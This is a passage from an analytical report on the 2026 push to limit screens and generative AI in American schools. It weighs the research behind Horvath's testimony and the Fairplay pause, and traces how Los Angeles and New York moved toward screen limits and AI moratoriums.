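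The testimony also said that students are off task for up to 38 minutes of every hour on classroom devices, citing a 2014 study titled *Unregulated use of laptops over time in large lecture classes*. A student with a personal laptop in a lecture hall has much more freedom than a fourth grader with a filtered Chromebook and a teacher a few feet away. The education writer Carl Hendrick repeated the figure in *A Latter-Day Luddite Pulls the Plug on EdTech*, a favorable review in Education Next. He presented it as a fact about students using classroom devices, without mentioning that it came from unregulated laptop use in large lectures.

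### Falling scores

Horvath opened his spoken testimony by saying, "Our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age." Average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, but they have since stalled or fallen in several rich countries. Horvath blames this change on the tools that schools adopted.

Horvath's dates fit poorly with the arrival of the iPad and the Chromebook, which came out in 2010 or later. His written testimony places the turn in the mid-2000s, and his newsletter places it around 2000. Hendrick, who admired the book, noted that the causes of the decline remain contested. In February, Horvath retreated somewhat, writing that the scores cannot show that young people are less intelligent, a caution missing from the clip that people shared. He now describes what they are losing as "school-ability", the kind of thinking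 that schools train.

Horvath also relies on international tests. According to Hendrick's review, he reports in the book that students who used computers for more than six hours a day scored 66 points lower on PISA than students who used none. In his testimony, he says more screen time always goes with lower scores. But in the OECD's 2022 figures, moderate users did better than non-users. Horvath responds that PISA's move from paper to computers unfairly lowered the scores of students unused to devices. That may explain some of the gap between moderate users and non-users, but the OECD report he cites covers the 2015 round, so it can't show how much of the 2022 gap is due to the move.

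His most ambitious argument uses the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American fourth and eighth graders. Horvath assigned each state a year in which digital technology became central to its schools, aligned the states' scores around that year, and found that scores rose before it and fell afterwards. He reported figures between −1.07 and −1.81 points a year, depending on grade and subject, and left out 2022 so the pandemic would not distort the result. He compares this to seat-belt laws, which states passed at different times and which reduced deaths each time.

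After the hearing, Horvath acknowledged that he had misspoken when he told senators that the dates marked one-to-one devices. They marked a broader shift. For most states without a clear mandate, he used the year state tests moved onto computers. A state can put its tests online without changing its teaching much, and Horvath argues elsewhere that states should do this. He cites a study of more than 25,000 people in which one digital practice test raised scores and further practice did not.

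The seat-belt comparison works only if scores fall in early-adopting states before they fall in late-adopting ones. Horvath reports that moving his dates by a year or two in either direction made no material difference, which he takes as a sign of strength, but it also suggests that his results depend little on the dates. More than half the states reached their turning point after 2012, and national scores began to fall around then, so almost anything that went wrong across the country in those years would produce a similar graph. Phones are an obvious candidate. A better test would compare early and late adopters in the same calendar years, as the studies of phone bans did.

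Horvath accepts that none of this proves cause and effect. He replies that the same correlation appears across many countries, subjects and tests, and that heavier use goes with lower scores. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but other causes could produce the same pattern, such as schools giving their weakest students the most computer practice.

Natalie Wexler, an education writer who shares much of Horvath's concern, made a different objection in *Has Technology "Broken" an Education System That Was "Just Fine"?* Horvath's book says that schools were doing well until devices arrived. Wexler pointed out that the gap between rich and poor American students had been widening for decades before 2010, and that many schools had stopped assigning whole books for reasons unrelated to devices, problems that removing laptops would not solve.

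### Whether the city campaigns relied on Horvath

In *The Viral Video That's Getting EdTech Wrong — Again*, the commentator Andrew Marcinek put Horvath at the center of a backlash reaching from Kansas to Los Angeles. Public accounts of the two city campaigns do not show a direct link to Horvath, though the timing makes some influence plausible, and Los Angeles parents very likely saw the video, which had two million views.

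The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes a leader of Schools Beyond Screens asking for a "science-backed approach" and another member worrying that learning software lacks rigorous proof. It attributes the Los Angeles campaign mostly to things parents had seen for themselves, such as video games on school devices, and does not mention Horvath. Schools Beyond Screens petitioned for an audit of recent technology contracts, a request that does not depend on any theory about falling intelligence.

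In New York, the documented link is with Fairplay. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, founded Parents for AI Caution, a member group of the AIM Coalition. She wrote in *A Week Inside* that she had helped draft Fairplay's statement. The coalition later gave Fairplay's letter to Chancellor Kamar Samuels, along with a petition and its own demand for a two-year moratorium. Clancy's account does not name Horvath either. He is connected to Fairplay through Cherkin, who testified beside him, but that does not show that either side used the other's figures.

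### The texts on New York's reading list

New York City Public Schools doesn't cite Horvath on its policy page. The page's resources for families include a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, and a Brookings Institution report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*. The district offers both as further reading and does not say that officials based the moratorium on either. The Brookings report is more relevant because it is about AI and students, while the pediatricians' statement concerns children's digital lives in general.

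Brookings worked with focus groups of students, parents, educators and technology experts in 50 countries, according to Black Enterprise. It concluded that AI in education can "undermine children's foundational development", and described the damage as daunting but fixable. Focus groups can show what people in very different school systems have noticed and what they fear, but not how much a particular tool helps or harms a child's learning. The conclusion is best read as a broad warning, and describing the damage as fixable suggests changing how schools use AI at least as much as removing it.

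Black Enterprise presented the Brookings report as apparent support for Horvath's data, but the two cover different subjects. Most of Horvath's studies predate chatbots, and Brookings did not try to explain two decades of test scores. Readers who saw the two together could easily conclude that research had settled a single question about screens.

### Fairplay's five-year pause

On 16 April 2026, as New York campaigners rallied at City Hall, Fairplay called for schools in the United States and Canada to stop using all student-facing generative AI, from preschool through twelfth grade, for five years. More than 250 experts and organizations backed the call, which Gioino (2026) covered for Fortune in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young*. During the pause, independent auditors would examine the products, governments would write rules, and a public registry would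 list every AI tool in schools. Any product that failed safety testing would be permanently banned.

This goes much further than either city did. It covers high schools, which New York partly exempted, and lasts five times as long as New York's moratorium.

Fairplay's report relies on two findings about learning. One comes from the MIT "cognitive debt" study, which tested only adults and was too small to support firm conclusions. The other, which Gioino attributes to OECD research, is that students who study with ChatGPT do worse on tests than those who study without it, even when the chatbot is instructed not to give direct answers. The Turkish mathematics trial supports the first part of that claim but contradicts the second, because students whose AI tutor gave hints did as well on the exam as students with textbooks.

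The report also states that generative AI has no proven educational benefit in schools. That is too strong as a general claim, because Nigerian secondary students who attended sessions with Microsoft Copilot learned more English, although they also had extra teaching. The claim is closer to the truth for an ordinary lesson in an American school.

Cherkin's own argument is that an adult who offloads a task to AI may lose some of a skill they already have, while a child may never build it. "If they're never building skills, they have none to offload," she told Gioino. The experiments with adults partly fit this, since AI seemed to do more harm to people who were still learning. Nobody has followed children long enough to test it properly.

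Other arguments in the report have little to do with test scores. It cites lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, though these are a stronger reason for New York's ban on companion chatbots than for removing a math tutor. It notes that therapists and counselors need licenses to work with children, while AI products do not. It warns that poorer schools will replace teachers with AI while richer schools keep theirs. It also cites a Pew survey in which 60% of teenagers said students at their school often use chatbots to cheat, though a ban on classroom software would not stop students from using chatbots for homework.

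### Who should have to prove what

Horvath and Fairplay agree most closely on the burden of proof. Cherkin asked Gioino to imagine a children's hospital offering a new drug and saying "just trust us". She said parents would be horrified, yet schools accept AI on those terms. She calls for the precautionary principle, under which a product with possible serious risks is not used until someone shows that it is safe. Horvath told Chalkbeat that ed tech sellers should bear the burden of proof, and that the evidence is much closer to proving harm than benefit.

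This argument is persuasive for a product that a school has not yet bought. The purchase would cost money and take up class time, the vendor has the data and an incentive to make large claims, and children can't opt out. A reader who commented on Sparks's essay sensibly suggested asking first what problem the tool is meant to solve, then whether the problem is real, and then whether the tool solves it better than anything the school already has.

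The campaigners compare AI products with medicines, which regulators approve based on trials in which some patients take them. If no student may use a product for five years, auditors can check its privacy, accuracy and answers to dangerous questions, but they can't find out whether children learn from it. A pause meant to produce evidence on learning would therefore need an exception for trials, but the campaigners mostly don't discuss this.

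Horvath has been inconsistent about trials. In written testimony, he asked Congress to require independent, replicated trials before federally funded products spread. In February, defending bills in Utah and other states against lobbyists who wanted proof of harm, he wrote that it is ethically impossible to demand long-term trials of specific products in children, because no ethics board would expose them to a tool that experts think harmful. But a trial that can show benefit can also show harm, so his objection would apply equally to the trials he asked Congress to require. Researchers have also run many such trials, including the ones in Peru and Delhi.

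Ordinary teaching materials rarely meet the standard either. A district that required two good trials of every worksheet and textbook would have few materials left. Treating AI more strictly therefore needs a reason specific to AI, such as the risk that it does the child's thinking, or the data it collects. Both reasons are reasonable, and they apply much more to an open chatbot than to a program that marks fraction exercises.

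It is less clear what to do about software already in use, because the effect of removing it depends on what replaces it. Horvath's argument about wasted money is useful because it doesn't require proof of harm. He estimates that Utah spent roughly $500 million on school technology between 2015 and 2025, and says that even if scores stayed flat, the state could have spent the money on small-group teaching or teacher training. That would justify reviewing each contract and ending the worst-value ones first, but it is a weaker argument for removing everything at once.

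### The case for judging value instead of minutes

Before the Senate hearing, 17 national education groups asked lawmakers to distinguish classroom technology from recreational screen time, according to edCircuit's *Leading Education Organizations Highlight Importance of Technology and Connectivity for Learning* (2026). In a letter on the website of the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN, 2026), a coalition also asked for continued federal support for school technology. Keith Krueger, the consortium's head, told The New York Times that software lets teachers adjust lessons to each student and check understanding as they go. The consortium's sponsors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

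Sparks argued that a laptop is a medium, like paper, and that a limit of 45 minutes a day treats an essay, a video game and a fractions exercise the same. Tracy Weeks of Instructure told Carrillo that broad bans amount to "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

Somebody has to judge whether a product is valuable, but the United States has about 13,000 school districts and no central authority that checks vendors' claims. *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating* (Parshall) quotes Christopher Saldaña, an education policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who said that districts can't afford to check the claims themselves and are "often at the mercy of whatever vendors are telling them". When companies ask schools to look at quality instead of minutes, few schools can do the testing this requires, and most products haven't been tested.

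Even the broad conclusions are in dispute. Parshall reported that tools that only drill new skills do not promote learning, while interactive and creative ones help. Horvath says nearly the reverse, that the benefits come from repetitive practice in subjects with right and wrong answers. Some of this disagreement may be about definitions, since Mindspark drills students but also adapts to them. The trials of adaptive practice support Horvath's view. Yet his testimony helped a movement that prefers to limit total minutes, which restricts the one kind of software he thinks works.

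His formal proposals were milder than his reputation. Besides trials, he asked for data protection, public disclosure of the evidence behind purchases, and age-appropriate screen limits in federally supported early education. He wrote that the debate was not about rejecting technology. But according to Sparks in *Edtech is worth fighting for (1 of 2)*, when someone asked how to improve ed tech, he compared the question to asking how to make anthrax better.

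### The state laws of 2026

Carrillo reported that by May, Alabama, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia had passed laws to reconsider technology's role in teaching or testing, and more than ten other states were considering restrictions. Utah and Alabama had acted first, in March.

Utah's law is the stricter of the two. It bans screens in classrooms from kindergarten through third grade, except for computer science lessons and tests, and stops schools from sending devices home with those children. The law took effect on 1 July and gave the state board of education until the end of the year to write a wider policy. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor, said the state was "not going to get this exactly right on the first try". Alabama's law instead requires the state's education department to set screen limits in early childhood education.

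In Missouri, such a bill won over both parties after its sponsors loosened it. A Republican introduced it with a limit of 45 minutes a day and compulsory cursive lessons. Kathy Steinhoff, a Democratic representative and former teacher, at first thought she could never support it. She said she understood the research but objected to prescribing how teachers should teach. Sponsors then dropped the fixed limit and let each district write its own policy. This left the hardest decision, which uses to keep, to the districts least able to make it. The bill passed the state House with strong bipartisan support and by 1 May was on its way to the state Senate.

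Lawmakers drew on research in some of these debates. A Vermont bill to let parents opt their children out of screens cited T. Philip Nichols, a Baylor University professor who argues that widespread computer use has not raised achievement. Horvath, who was campaigning for the bills in Utah, Vermont and Tennessee, said decades of studies had informed them. Privacy may have mattered as much, and lawmakers could act on it without judging how much screens affect learning. A Utah state investigation found that 61% of the educational software it examined shared student data with third parties, and 36% shared it with advertisers.

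The laws had so far changed little in most schools. In a 2026 survey by the EdWeek Research Center, which Parshall cited, 74% of teachers and school leaders said parents' objections had not led their schools to cut technology spending, and that their schools had no plans to make such cuts. Teachers in the survey thought the technology helped students master skills but harmed their behavior and wellbeing.

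## Los Angeles: from screen-time limits to a block on AI

Los Angeles parents began campaigning against classroom screens in 2025, and by June 2026 the school board had limited every student's time on school devices. The parents also asked for a moratorium on AI. The board did not adopt one, but by 2 September staff had blocked AI without a vote and without telling the parents.

### Earlier technology failures

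The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) had already seen two ambitious technology projects fail. In 2013 it set out to give an iPad to each of its 650,000 students within two years. *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that the tablets arrived slowly and got little use in classrooms, and that the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts. The investigation ended without charges.

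Ten years later the district approved a $6.2 million deal with a little-known startup for an AI chatbot called Ed. Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent, launched it on stage in March 2024 "with all the hubris of a startup founder", in the words of LAist's *California’s two biggest school districts botched AI deals*. About three months later the startup went out of business and the chatbot shut down. Langreo and Prothero mention allegations that the company had mishandled student data, and The Star reported that federal prosecutors charged the startup's founder with defrauding investors.

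Neither project provides much evidence on whether technology helps children learn, because the iPad program never ran as planned and Ed barely ran. But both gave parents a reason to doubt the district when it said it had checked a product.

In a smaller incident, teachers assigned fourth graders an AI app to make portraits of Pippi Longstocking, the fictional Swedish schoolgirl, and the app produced sexualized images. The district said it reviewed how classes had used the app and worked with the company on stronger content controls. Parents called the incident "Pippigate", and LAist reported doubts about whether California's AI guidelines for schools would have prevented it.

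### The parents' campaign

When Lila Byock's oldest son was 11, his school penalized him for not having his iPad in PE class. Byock asked why so much of the teaching was digital. She told Carrillo that the school more or less answered that it had got the devices during the pandemic and might as well keep using them. She began talking to other parents, and in 2025 they formed Schools Beyond Screens, which has since grown to thousands of parents.

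Many of their complaints were about what children did on school devices when they were supposed to be working. Seshadri (2026) interviewed Katie Pace, who does not consider herself an anti-tech parent, for the news site EdSource. Pace's eighth-grade daughter did all her assignments on a Chromebook and spent hours of class time watching cat videos and makeup tutorials. Another parent, Julie Edwards, tried hiding her daughter's Chromebook, but the school required time on i-Ready, the math and reading program. Her daughter would finish her math and then play Minecraft. Edwards eventually moved her to a charter school that does not use such technology.

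The district told EdSource that elementary students averaged 31 to 50 minutes a day on screens at school, and secondary students 86 to 128. These figures are consistent with the parents' accounts, since some students can watch videos for hours while the average stays low. The averages may also be too low. Blume reports in *LA Unified School District to vote on restricting student screen time* that Nick Melvoin, the board member who wrote the screen-time resolution, understood that the district could not add up a student's time across all programs and devices.

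AI was a smaller part of the campaign at first, though it was already some members' main worry. Sandra Martinez Roe, a children's author with a son in fourth grade, told Langreo and Prothero that generative AI was unregulated and poorly vetted, and that the district should spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead. Vincent Kirk, who teaches English at Belmont High School, stopped using screens in class after learning that most of his students had relied on AI for their midterm papers. He told Seshadri that after a few months of panic, students wrote with more depth, took part more and seemed calmer. He had no comparison class, and he removed laptops along with AI, so the improvement can't be credited to the absence of AI alone. But the experiments on chatbots also found the clearest harm when students used them to copy.

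Stephen Aguilar, an education professor at the University of Southern California, was less sure that screens were to blame. He told Seshadri that the trouble might come from the technology, a lack of training or how schools had set it up, and that a policy written without finding out which would treat only the symptom. This is a fair criticism of a uniform time limit, but it applies less to the parents' first demand, which was for the district to investigate.

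The group made that demand in a petition, *Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks*, which it started after the chatbot's collapse. The group asked for an audit of recent technology contracts to make sure the tools were "safe, legal and effective", and more than 1,000 people signed. At one elementary school, Alisha Mernick, who teaches art education at a state university, helped families opt out of i-Ready. She argued that its animations and reward points would replace a child's own motivation to learn. Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, told The New York Times that the techniques resemble the rewards teachers already use in class.

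The group also went directly to the board. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, a member who helped draft the resolution, told Chalkbeat that the parents started coming in December 2025 and were "relentless". Several board members have small children, and she thought the campaign worked because it was "a parent-to-parent connection". She agreed that the parents she heard from were mostly middle- and upper-class, which she attributed to their having free time and being able to travel downtown to meetings, but she said this did not make their concerns less important. Because of this imbalance, the board knew much less about what poorer families wanted.

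### The April resolution

Melvoin's resolution, *Using Technology with Intention*, entered the board's public record on 10 March 2026. He had sponsored the district's phone ban in 2024, and he told LAist that some students who could no longer use phones at lunch were using their computers instead. He also estimated that few Los Angeles classrooms used screens in ways that benefited students, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

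Parents influenced the resolution's wording. Ortiz Franklin said the first draft required the district to consider eliminating one-to-one devices in the early years, and parents replied, "Don't consider it. Just do it." The board then made eliminating them a requirement. It passed the resolution on 21 April by six votes to none, with one recusal, as reported in Ada Derana's *Los Angeles schools set limits on classroom screen time* (2026).

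The resolution required staff to write a policy with daily and weekly screen-time limits for each grade. Students would have no devices before second grade, except for required tests, and could not open YouTube or other streaming sites on their own. It encouraged schools to use laptop carts or computer labs in grades 2 to 5 and asked teachers to assign more work on paper. The district also had to produce an itemized report on its classroom technology contracts, which met part of the petition's demand. Board members also discussed a review of i-Ready, and The Educator's Room reported clapping and cheering whenever they mentioned it.

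### The research behind the resolution

Melvoin cited studies for the change, and the board described its limits as research-based. The resolution says that excessive screen time "can be associated with" a list of harms, and it refers to the American Academy of Pediatrics and to federal survey data. K-12 Dive reported further claims from Melvoin's speech on the day of the vote. Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*, drawing on Reuters, described research on children aged 8 to 11. Sorted by subject, the claims are:

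| Subject | Claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Lower academic achievement, weaker cognition, shorter attention span | Resolution |
| Learning | Lower cognitive scores among 8- to 11-year-olds with high screen time | Reuters |
| Mental health | More anxiety and depression, addictive behavior, difficulty managing emotions | Resolution |
| Mental health | More social anxiety among adolescents with addiction-like use of short videos | Resolution |
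| Sleep | Disrupted sleep | Melvoin's speech |
| Weight | Higher risk of obesity among 8- to 11-year-olds with high screen time | Reuters |
| Eyesight | Vision problems | Resolution |
| Amount of use | Half of 12- to 17-year-olds have four or more hours of screen time a day | Resolution |

Most of the list is about health. The claims about learning are correlations with screen time in general, not with lessons on a school laptop. The Peruvian and Swedish studies of schools handing out laptops and the experiments comparing reading on paper and on screen would have been more relevant. Langreo and Prothero noted that research on classroom screen time is more limited, so educators have to interpret broader findings.

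The district estimates that secondary students spend about one and a half to two hours a day on screens at school, which would be at most about half of the four-hour total in the federal figure. If phones and television at home cause the poor sleep and anxiety, a limit at school will do little to reduce either. Supporters can answer that school minutes add to the total, and that a required Chromebook makes it harder for parents to set limits at home, as Edwards found. The second point is a good argument against sending devices home, but a weaker one against a supervised half hour in class.

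Ortiz Franklin said she was moved by her own young children's interest in screens and by the distracted students she saw during classroom visits. She and Melvoin had also read *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book about smartphones and young people's mental health. When Chalkbeat asked whether the limits would raise achievement, she said she hoped so, "but that for me wasn't the first goal". She wanted students to talk to each other more about what they were learning. Flat test scores would therefore not mean the policy had failed by her standard, though they would disappoint anyone who supported it because of the claims about achievement.

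Jared Horvath's Senate testimony had a clearer influence in San Diego. KPBS's *Parents push San Diego Unified to limit classroom screen use* (2026) quotes a mother there, Renne Catalano-Gussman, who took from it that children learn best with a teacher, pencil and paper. She said the data were "validating people's intuitions". Many Los Angeles parents probably used research the same way. They had seen the videos and games first, and the studies gave their objections more authority.

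### The June policy

On 23 June the board approved the detailed limits with six votes in favor (Dale and Yu, 2026). The board president, Scott Schmerelson, recused himself because he owns Google stock. The last column below shows each weekly limit averaged over five school days.

| Grades | Limit on school devices | Start | Minutes per school day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1 | No use | August 2026 | 0 |
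| 2–3 | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week, including homework | November 2026 | 20 |
| 4–5 | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week, including homework | November 2026 | 30 |
| 6–8 | 60 minutes a week per subject, including homework, up to 360 in all | January 2027 | 72 |
| 9–12 | 90 minutes a week per subject, up to 600 in all | January 2027 | 120 |

These limits are firmer than the ones New York recommended in September and stricter than the April resolution suggested, which gave an hour a day as its example for grades 3 to 5. In June, Melvoin successfully proposed lower limits for several grades and had the secondary-school limits set by subject, because five or six teachers would struggle to share one daily allowance. Computer science, graphic design, yearbook and official tests are exempt, and students with disabilities may use devices as much as they need.

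If the district's estimates of current use are right, the policy will affect younger students most. Elementary students averaged 31 to 50 minutes a day on district devices at school and another 9 to 15 at home, so a limit of 20 or 30 minutes cuts their use roughly in half. High school students averaged 86 to 128 minutes at school and their limit works out to 120, so the average high school student may barely notice it, except in a subject that depends heavily on laptops.

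i-Ready will take up much of what remains for the youngest. The district has recommended about 90 minutes a week on the program. That would leave a third grader 10 minutes a week for everything else, including homework, and a fifth grader an hour. Unless schools cut back on i-Ready, a policy that began partly with parents' complaints about the program could leave it as almost the only thing a seven-year-old does on a school computer.

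District officials said they had received nearly 19,000 responses from the community since May. People most often mentioned students' focus and attention, along with mental health, online safety and privacy. Respondents chose to take part, so the total is better evidence of how many people cared than of what a typical family thinks. Teachers share the concern about classroom devices and attention, and the research on attention is more convincing than the research on sleep or weight.

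The main objection was about unequal access. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board she did not want the children to lose tools that could help them read and learn. The district's own officials warned that the policy could set back efforts to close the digital divide for students with the greatest needs. Staff replied that students of any age could still borrow a device to use at home.

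The district's research office noted that access to a device does not improve results without adult supervision and engagement. Families differ widely in how much supervision they can provide, so the office said unrestricted take-home devices raise equity concerns of their own. This is the most direct use of learning research in the Los Angeles record, and it is consistent with the studies from Peru and Chicago. Still, average results don't resolve the concern of Garcia, whose grandchildren may be among those who use a computer well and have no other way to get one. The loans are a reasonable answer if families know about them.

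Some school officials and staff had more practical concerns. Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president, voted for the policy but warned that schools might end up counting minutes instead of evaluating what students learned, and that teachers might stop assigning multimedia projects. The administrators' union complained in Teamsters Local 2010's *Questions We Should Be Asking About LAUSD’s New Screen Time Resolution* that schools too often have to "build the plane while flying it". A teacher interviewed for Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026) said his school had space for a lab but no lab budget, so less screen time would not necessarily mean better lessons there.

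Byock said in June that parents in Atlanta, Washington and Houston were trying to repeat the campaign's success. The Long Beach Post reported that parents in Long Beach, just south of Los Angeles, had formed a chapter of Schools Beyond Screens. Leonie Haimson, the New York activist behind the AI petition there, interviewed the Los Angeles group's policy director for *How parents convinced Los Angeles school board to limit screen time* on Talk Out of School. Campaigners in the two cities could therefore learn from each other's methods.

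### How staff blocked AI

On the day of the June vote, Byock and other parents also asked the board for a moratorium on AI until a committee had issued guidance on it. The board created the committee but set no limits on students' use of AI. As far as board members knew, the earlier rule for older students still applied.

Staff switched on the filter sometime in the ten weeks between that vote and the committee's first meeting on 2 September. Blume and Dale (2026) both reported on the meeting, but neither says when the filter was switched on. Staff most likely did it at the start of the school year in mid-August. Illingworth's account places it then, Blume describes a moratorium for the current school year, and Kelly Gonez, the committee's chair, contrasted the new rule with "last year's policy".

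Hardly anyone outside the administration seems to have known that the block was coming. On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) still told readers how they could help decide the matter. The next morning, *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) treated a ban as a question for the committee. A few hours later, parents from Schools Beyond Screens were revising their speeches at the podium. Martinez Roe began by asking the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it.

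Chief academic officer Pia Sadaqatmal and the head of technology explained the block to the committee, but neither news report names the senior administrator who ordered it. Officials gave only brief reasons. Sadaqatmal said that AI is an emerging technology, and a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed "instructional use and safeguards".

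The June vote is a weak basis for the AI block, though Blume says administrators acted in its spirit. The screen-time policy mostly limits minutes, and high school students can use most educational software within those minutes. The block removes AI software completely, however briefly a student would use it. It also took effect in high schools months before their screen-time limits, which start in January 2027. Staff may have judged correctly what the board wanted, but the board had considered AI in June and chosen to study it first.

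Board members were more uneasy about the process than about the result. Gonez told the committee that she largely agreed with the restrictions, though she did not expect a permanent pause. Melvoin did not object to them either, but he said the decision "didn't really come from the board" and that he had mixed feelings about that. The screen-time limits had been put to two public votes and had drawn a cost estimate, a warning about equity and thousands of comments. The AI block took effect without any of this scrutiny, even though it removed tools that had been approved for teenagers.

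### Which causes mattered most

Research on AI and learning explains little of the Los Angeles block. No official quoted on 2 September referred to a study, and the research behind the April resolution concerned screens in general. Administrators may have read about the Turkish mathematics trial or the MIT essay study, but they did not say that either had influenced them. Bridie Lee thanked staff for listening to the evidence, but the reasons staff gave did not depend on it, since a district can decide to review a new technology before children use it simply because it is new.

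The change of superintendent probably removed an obstacle. Chalkbeat described Carvalho as an enthusiastic promoter of both AI in education and i-Ready, and a superintendent who had staked so much on a chatbot would have found it awkward to block chatbots two years later. By the April vote, Andrés Chait was acting superintendent. Chalkbeat reported in May that Carvalho was on leave after an FBI raid on his home, and he resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged him with a crime. The effect of his departure on the AI block should not be overstated, because the district had also been the first to block ChatGPT in December 2022, when he was in charge. His departure matters less for the screen-time limits, which six board members supported and which he could not have vetoed.

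Caution about vendors fits the official explanation better. A district would be likely to talk about "safeguards" after its last chatbot supplier had collapsed amid allegations about student data and an AI app had given its fourth graders sexualized images. The block was also easy to carry out because the district's filtering software already sorted websites by type, so staff could shut off a whole category without assessing each product. However, no official named Ed or the Pippi Longstocking incident as a reason. Past failures alone also don't explain why staff acted in the summer of 2026, since the district had gone on allowing approved AI tools for two years after Ed closed.

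The parents' campaign explains the timing best. In June it asked for a pause on AI until the committee had finished its work, and within weeks staff introduced nearly that. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since a pause during a review is an obvious step for a nervous administration. It is also odd that staff would give in to a pressure group without telling it. Most likely, the parents changed what the board wanted, and administrators then took the cautious course, correctly expecting that no board member would object. The parents therefore influenced the AI block indirectly, whereas their influence on the screen-time limits shows in the text. The AI block is also less secure than those limits, because staff imposed it without a vote and could lift it the same way.

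## New York City: from draft guidance to a moratorium

New York's moratorium followed nine months of public campaigning, so its origins are easier to trace than those of the Los Angeles block. In March 2026 the city published guidance that left students' use of AI mostly to teachers' judgment, and in September it suspended that use for two-thirds of its students.

### The coalition and its members

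The AIM Coalition (Coalition for an AI Moratorium) started in fall 2025. It held a forum on 6 December with a state senator, teachers, students and parents, and had posted its petition by 22 December, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Our forum on the risks of using AI in schools* (2025). The tech group of the city's Democratic Socialists of America published the petition's text as *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, a memo to Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani's transition team. In it, the group asked Mamdani to make a moratorium a priority of his first 100 days.

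Parents were only part of the coalition. Leonie Haimson, who wrote the petition, runs Class Size Matters, a nonprofit that campaigns for smaller classes. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution has a doctorate in political science and sits on one of the city's Community Education Councils, the parent bodies that advise its 32 local school districts. MORE-UFT is a rank-and-file caucus within the United Federation of Teachers, the city's main teachers' union. Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026) also lists a climate group, a statewide education advocacy group and a political action committee.

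The members had different reasons for joining. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the teachers' union caucus MORE-UFT, called AI in schools "a labor issue" and worried that it would take skill out of teaching. The caucus did not speak for the whole union, whose president, Michael Mulgrew, contributed a friendly statement to the city's announcement of the March guidance.

Haimson had already tried to influence the policy through a working group. The previous chancellor appointed her to it in June 2025 to help propose rules for AI. In her April slides, *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI* (Haimson, 2026), she said the department refused to give the group even a list of the AI products in schools, citing nondisclosure agreements with the companies.

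The coalition also had political connections. Touré reported that one member organization had endorsed Mamdani and another had met with his campaign (*Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*, 2026). Before the primary, Mamdani had told the political action committee that he would work with parents, teachers and students to set guardrails before any expansion of AI. Campaigners could present a moratorium as something he had more or less promised. He could also order one, because the mayor controls the city's schools.

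### What the petition asked for

The petition asked for a two-year moratorium on generative AI. The moratorium would block new contracts for products that use AI and pause existing contracts for those that students use or that collect student data for commercial purposes. The city would spend the two years working out how to assess AI's effects on learning, privacy and the environment.

The privacy argument had the best local evidence. Haimson and the other signers objected that Amira, the reading program, collects recordings of children's voices, although the state's education department had said schools should not collect such data without consulting parents. They also argued that many AI companies violate state law by using student data to improve their products. A later audit by the state comptroller helped their case. It counted at least 141 student data breaches between 2023 and 2025,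 according to City & State's *Dems and GOP agree, we need an AI moratorium* (2026), an opinion piece by Clancy and the council member Alexa Avilés. These breaches are a reason to distrust the city's handling of student data in general, but the campaigners did not show that AI products caused them.

The environmental argument was a weaker case for a school policy. The petition quoted an estimate that data centers would soon use as much electricity as Japan or Russia, but that figure covers data centers worldwide, and a school district's share would be tiny. The petition also argued that the city could spend the money on child care, smaller classes or building repairs.

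### The studies behind the claims about learning

The signers wrote that AI "undermines children's ability to learn" and harms critical thinking and creativity. They cited two pieces of research. They said a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found no gains in teaching or learning from AI in schools, but a lack of gains is not evidence of harm. They also cited the MIT essay study along with a claim that AI use "rewires your brain", but that small study of adults can't support the claim.

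The petition also said, without naming a study, that students do worse when AI teaches them instead of a person. The Turkish mathematics trial does not show this, because a teacher taught every class. At Harvard, physics students learned more from an AI tutor than in class.

In her slides, Haimson also linked to the Turkish trial as evidence of AI's effect on learning. She summarized it as showing that the more time students spent with AI, the worse they did, but the trial compared kinds of help, not amounts of time. She cited an article that reported only a negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical thinking, and an article on creativity from the Wharton business school.

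The claims had been more careful three months earlier. In January, Class Size Matters' *Need for rigorous protections for AI use in schools* (2026) acknowledged that no research existed on the long-term effects of AI and described the evidence on learning as pointing to potential harm.

From January the campaigners also had the Brookings report, which soon became their main source. Its researchers had reviewed more than 400 studies and held interviews and focus groups. They concluded that for now "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". This was a judgment about risk, but by June Avilés and Clancy were citing Brookings for what sounds like a measured result, that AI in classrooms "produces a net-negative impact" on children's thinking.

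The sources support a narrower claim that students can learn less when a chatbot gives them the answers. But neither the MIT nor the Turkish experiment included children below ninth grade, the group whose use of AI the city later suspended.

### The traffic-light guidance

Kamar Samuels became chancellor in January and released the city's first AI guidance on 24 March. It used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. Recommended uses included brainstorming, scheduling and writing first drafts of routine messages (New York City Public Schools, 2026). The guidance prohibited AI for grading, counseling, monitoring behavior or writing the legal plans of students with disabilities.

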